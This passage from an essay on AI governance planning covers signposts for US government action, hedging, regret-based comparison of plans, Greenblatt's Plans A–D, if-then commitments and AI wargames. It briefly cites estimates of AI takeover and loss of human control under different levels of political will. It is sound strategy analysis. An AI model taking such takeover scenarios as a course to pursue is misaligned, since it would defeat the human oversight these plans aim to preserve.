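| 31 December 2026 | All six companies have hired an external auditor | Some have not, and the White House does nothing about it |
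| 31 January 2027 | The accord's minimum standards list test results that rule out a release | The standards are late, or only describe procedures |
| 12 February 2027 | The task force proposes compulsory checks before release | It proposes only voluntary measures, or misses the date |
| 30 June 2027 | A congressional committee has approved a bill that lets officials block a model | No such bill has had a committee vote |
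| 31 December 2027 | Officials have held back a model before release and named the danger | They have restricted dangerous models only after release |

A good signpost should be hard to fake, and a president can reverse a speech the next day, so Trump's speeches are not on the list. A company could still hire a weak auditor, so even the first signpost needs someone to check the contract. The last signpost may show nothing, because if no dangerous model is due for release in 2027, the government will have a clean record without having been tested.

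### What to do now and what can wait

Few organisations can take every useful action at once. To decide which actions can wait, Dewar and colleagues first ask whether there will be a warning that the assumption is failing. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time to finish it. If there won't be a warning, the action can wait only if people could finish it quickly enough after the assumption fails. All other actions are candidates for starting now.

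Recruiting and training government testers takes years, but a new president can revoke an executive order in a day. Building that workforce is therefore a shaping action to begin immediately, as is passing a law that lets officials delay a release but requires them to state their reasons. Such a law might have prevented some of the confusion in June.

An emergency line between AI companies and senior officials would also help. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster warning gives a president more time to decide, though it doesn't ensure that the president will act.

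Hedging actions are for the opposite case, in which the government lets a dangerous model through. If the danger is hacking, developers could give the makers of important software early access to the model so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. State attorneys general and European regulators could prepare cases they can bring without the federal government. Hospitals and businesses could arrange a second AI supplier, which would also protect them from an order like the one in June, when customers lost two models without notice.

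### Robust decision making

Hedges take money and attention, so planners eventually have to compare whole plans. They can use *robust decision making* to do this when people cannot agree on the odds. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures, instead of the best plan for the most likely one. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) lists assumption-based planning among the methods the approach combines. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, work out which conditions make a plan fail, then try to repair the plan.

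*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which cost estimates depended on an institutional assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that if the law lapsed and terrorists struck, Congress would pay nothing to property owners without insurance.

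RAND's analysts varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of the uninsured losses, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. They found that the law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation except zero. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, probably because zero looked like the neutral choice, and so reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they are describing their own work.

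### Regret

One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any available plan could have achieved in the same future. Here are three plans for AI and three ways the US government might respond. In a hostile response, the government pushes developers to drop their safeguards. The percentages, all invented, are the chance of a catastrophe.

| Plan | Strong response | Weak response | Hostile response | Largest regret |
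|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the government | 2% | 20% | 30% | 16 points |
| Assume no help | 6% | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Mixed | 4% | 11% | 16% | 2 points |

If the response is strong, relying on the government is best, with a 2 percent risk. Planning for no help is best in the other two futures, with risks of 10 and 14 percent. The mixed plan's risk is 2, 1 and 2 percentage points above the lowest in the three futures, so someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret would choose it.

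Anyone willing to put a probability on a strong response can go further. Call it *p*, and suppose the two bad responses are equally likely. The expected risk, in percent, is then:

rely on the government = 25 − 23*p*

assume no help = 12 − 6*p*

mixed = 13.5 − 9.5*p*

Relying on the government is best only if *p*, the chance of a strong response, is more than about 85 percent, and assuming no help is best if *p* is less than about 43 percent. The mixed plan is best between those figures. Two people who put *p* at 50 and 80 percent disagree a lot about American politics, but they should choose the same plan.

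This also shows how useful a signpost is. Suppose a planner starts with a 60 percent chance of a strong government response and watches whether the task force proposes compulsory checks by 12 February. If the government is heading for a strong response, there is a 25 percent chance that the date passes without a proposal. Otherwise, there is a 75 percent chance. If no proposal arrives by then, the chance of a strong response falls to 33 percent, and the planner should switch to assuming no help. If one does, the chance rises to 82 percent, which is still too low to justify relying on the government.

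Lempert and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment with a water agency in Southern California and found a large benefit. In their computer model, the agency's 25-year plan cost far too much in about 120 of 200 possible futures. When they kept the same first steps but let the agency check supply and demand every five years and adjust the plan, that number fell to about 30.

A choice based on regret can, awkwardly, depend on plans nobody would pick. For example, a fourth plan in the table might have developers move abroad, with risks of 20, 20 and 4 percent. This plan is terrible unless the government turns hostile, but it lowers the best achievable risk in that future from 14 to 4 percent. The mixed plan's largest regret then rises to 12 points, and the largest regret from assuming no help rises to 10, so assuming no help replaces the mixed plan as the choice.

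Other decision rules favour different plans. Someone who cares only about the worst case should assume no help from the start, because that plan's highest risk is 14 percent and the mixed plan's is 16. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines robust satisficing, which favours a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. If "well enough" means a risk below 15 percent, only the no-help plan passes in all three futures. If it means below 12 percent, no plan passes in all three, but the mixed plan and the no-help plan each pass in two.

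A mixed plan can also be worse than either of its parts. If splitting the effort left both halves too weak, and the risks were 5, 14 and 20 percent, its largest regret would be 6 points, and the plan that assumes no help would be the better choice. A plan can also easily seem to assume no help when it depends on companies or courts that could fail for the same reason as the government.

### Plans for different levels of political will

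Several people working on AI strategy have proposed ways of planning for uncertain governments. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested writing separate plans for different levels of political will:

- Plan A is for a world in which governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down.
- Plan B is for one in which the US government takes the danger seriously but has no such agreement.
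- Plan C is for one in which the leading company will spend its lead on safety without much help from the government.
- Plan D is for one in which the companies race, and perhaps ten people inside each are trying to get safety measures adopted.

Plan D and Plan A call for different safety work. Under Plan D, a safety measure is useful only if it demands little enough for a busy company to accept it, whereas Plan A leaves years for research. Greenblatt at first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. By mid-2026 the Plan A estimate had risen to about 19 percent, partly because Greenblatt had redefined the plan.

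AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has since set out a detailed version of Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, the plans for when political will is low need at least as much attention as Plan A.

Critics object that sorting plans by political will treats it as fixed, when changing it may be the most useful thing to do. A researcher who accepts Plan D could help bring it about. But the scheme also lets one compare efforts to raise political will with efforts to cope without it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of Plan A's world and a 90 percent chance of Plan D's. With Greenblatt's later figures, the overall risk is 42.4 percent. Raising the chance of Plan A's world to 20 percent would lower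 the overall risk by 2.6 percentage points. Better work inside companies, enough to cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 42 percent, would lower it by 2.7 points. On those numbers, both kinds of work lower the risk by about the same amount, so the choice between them should depend on what a person is good at.

### Building capacity before it is needed

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form its dangers will take, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that building the capacity for it takes years. On these assumptions, governments should start building that capacity before they know which rules they will need.

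Winter and Bullock's proposals include protecting whistleblowers, making companies report test results to the government, and hiring more people who can evaluate models. They think these would hardly slow companies down. The reporting rules that the Biden administration proposed, for instance, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit, since even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost.

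A government that builds this capacity can't control what its successor does with it, as the AI Safety Institute's change of purpose showed. Detailed knowledge of companies' models would help a responsible government prevent a disaster, but it would also help a hostile one force developers to remove their safeguards. Building capacity is therefore a good way to strengthen a weak government response, but it offers little protection against a hostile government.

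Winter and Bullock would limit the risk by keeping agencies' powers narrow and supervised by Congress. They also argue that governments will intervene in such a powerful technology whether or not they are ready, and that badly informed governments will be more heavy-handed. The June order, issued less than two months after their essay was published, supports this. Officials who had worked with Anthropic's models for longer might have asked for a specific repair instead of a rule about nationality that the company could not apply. The argument is convincing for testing and reporting, but weaker for the power to seize or redirect a model, where an unprepared government may be safer than a capable one with bad intentions.

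People who want strict rules immediately also object that a government waiting for clear evidence may wait too long. *AI 2027* leaves its characters only about two months. Capable officials would notice a danger sooner, but someone would still have to decide that the time for preparation was over.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* settles that decision in advance by naming a trigger and the action that must follow. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that outside experts cannot get around. In his 2024 case for such commitments, Holden Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. The commitment also imposes little burden until the danger appears.

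A trigger's usefulness depends heavily on its wording. Hastings-Woodhouse found in September 2025 that Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would move a model to the company's next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores at which it would act. A company can interpret a vague trigger in a way that avoids acting, and it can rewrite a clear one. Companies have kept some of these promises and dropped others.

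Precise triggers have a different weakness, which is that they go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock's answer is to write the commitment into law and let an agency update the definition. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a government-run AI project, recommends requiring people to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop, so that officials have time to notice a badly drawn trigger. Together these remedies answer most of the objection, but they depend again on the original assumption, because an agency that answers to the president can loosen a trigger as well as tighten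 it. A private commitment between a company and its auditor or insurer would protect better against such loosening, though it would constrain the company less.

### Whether these methods work

There is little evidence that planners who use such methods do better than those who don't. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that no short-term test can prove a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for years would not help without a rival plan to compare it with. So they ask only whether planners find the method useful.

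Most of the success stories come from people who were involved. In late 2000, Dewar and colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He looked taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar claims only that the company was less surprised than it would have been otherwise.

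Dewar and colleagues repeat a more impressive story from Peter Schwartz, who once led the scenario team at the oil company Shell. In the early 1980s Shell's planners imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold Europe cheap gas, and they identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of the people who might lead such a change. Shell worked to cut the cost of a huge North Sea gas platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier. The planners had asked what would make a Soviet leader change course, which many political analysts had not. But Shell wrote many scenarios, and people don't retell the ones that led it to prepare for something that never happened.

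GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents five new scenarios built from six major uncertainties. It says that officials across the British government have widely used its earlier set of AI scenarios, but wide use doesn't show that the scenarios improved their decisions.

Philip Tetlock's experiments are a reason for caution about detailed scenarios. After experts worked through detailed stories about, for instance, how Canada might break up or stay together, they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. Each story made its ending seem more likely, and the experts did not lower their estimates for the other outcomes enough to compensate. Experts who drew on many sources and doubted themselves were usually the better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates the most, perhaps because they found it easiest to imagine how each story could happen.

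If a group gives each of three mutually exclusive outcomes a 40 percent chance, the mistake shows up only when someone adds the figures and gets 120 percent. Someone who reads a single vivid scenario about an AI race has no total to check. Assumption-based planning carries the same risk, since Dewar and colleagues advise planners to imagine each failure as vividly as they can. Planners can guard against this by writing down their probabilities before the exercise, and by using the stories to decide what to do rather than to judge what is likely.

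Scenarios may still improve choices without improving forecasts. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts on transport infrastructure and found that working through several scenarios made them favour more flexible investments but did not make them less confident in their judgments overall. These methods try to encourage a preference for flexibility, though the experiments could not show whether the flexible investments paid off.

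### AI wargames

In the wargame *Intelligence Rising*, teams of participants make the decisions of governments and AI companies over several years of imaginary AI progress. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games that they and other facilitators had run over four years. Races between the teams were common and destabilising, and avoiding a catastrophe usually took cooperation between rivals. Players reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Cyberattacks mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

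These results are the facilitators' observations, not measurements from a controlled experiment. The 43 games also share a set of rules and a small group of designers. If the rules reward whoever gets ahead, races will keep appearing, and playing more games would not show whether real companies face the same rewards. Players also have only an afternoon at stake, so a team leader who gives up an advantage in the game may not do so when running a real company.

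Wargames are better at finding assumptions that planners have missed than at estimating how often those assumptions would fail. A player acting as president may refuse to sign an order that the plan relies on, or a company's team may restrict its best model to internal use to avoid a test. One such refusal is enough to show that a step needs a signpost and a hedge, but it is very weak evidence of how often a real president would refuse.
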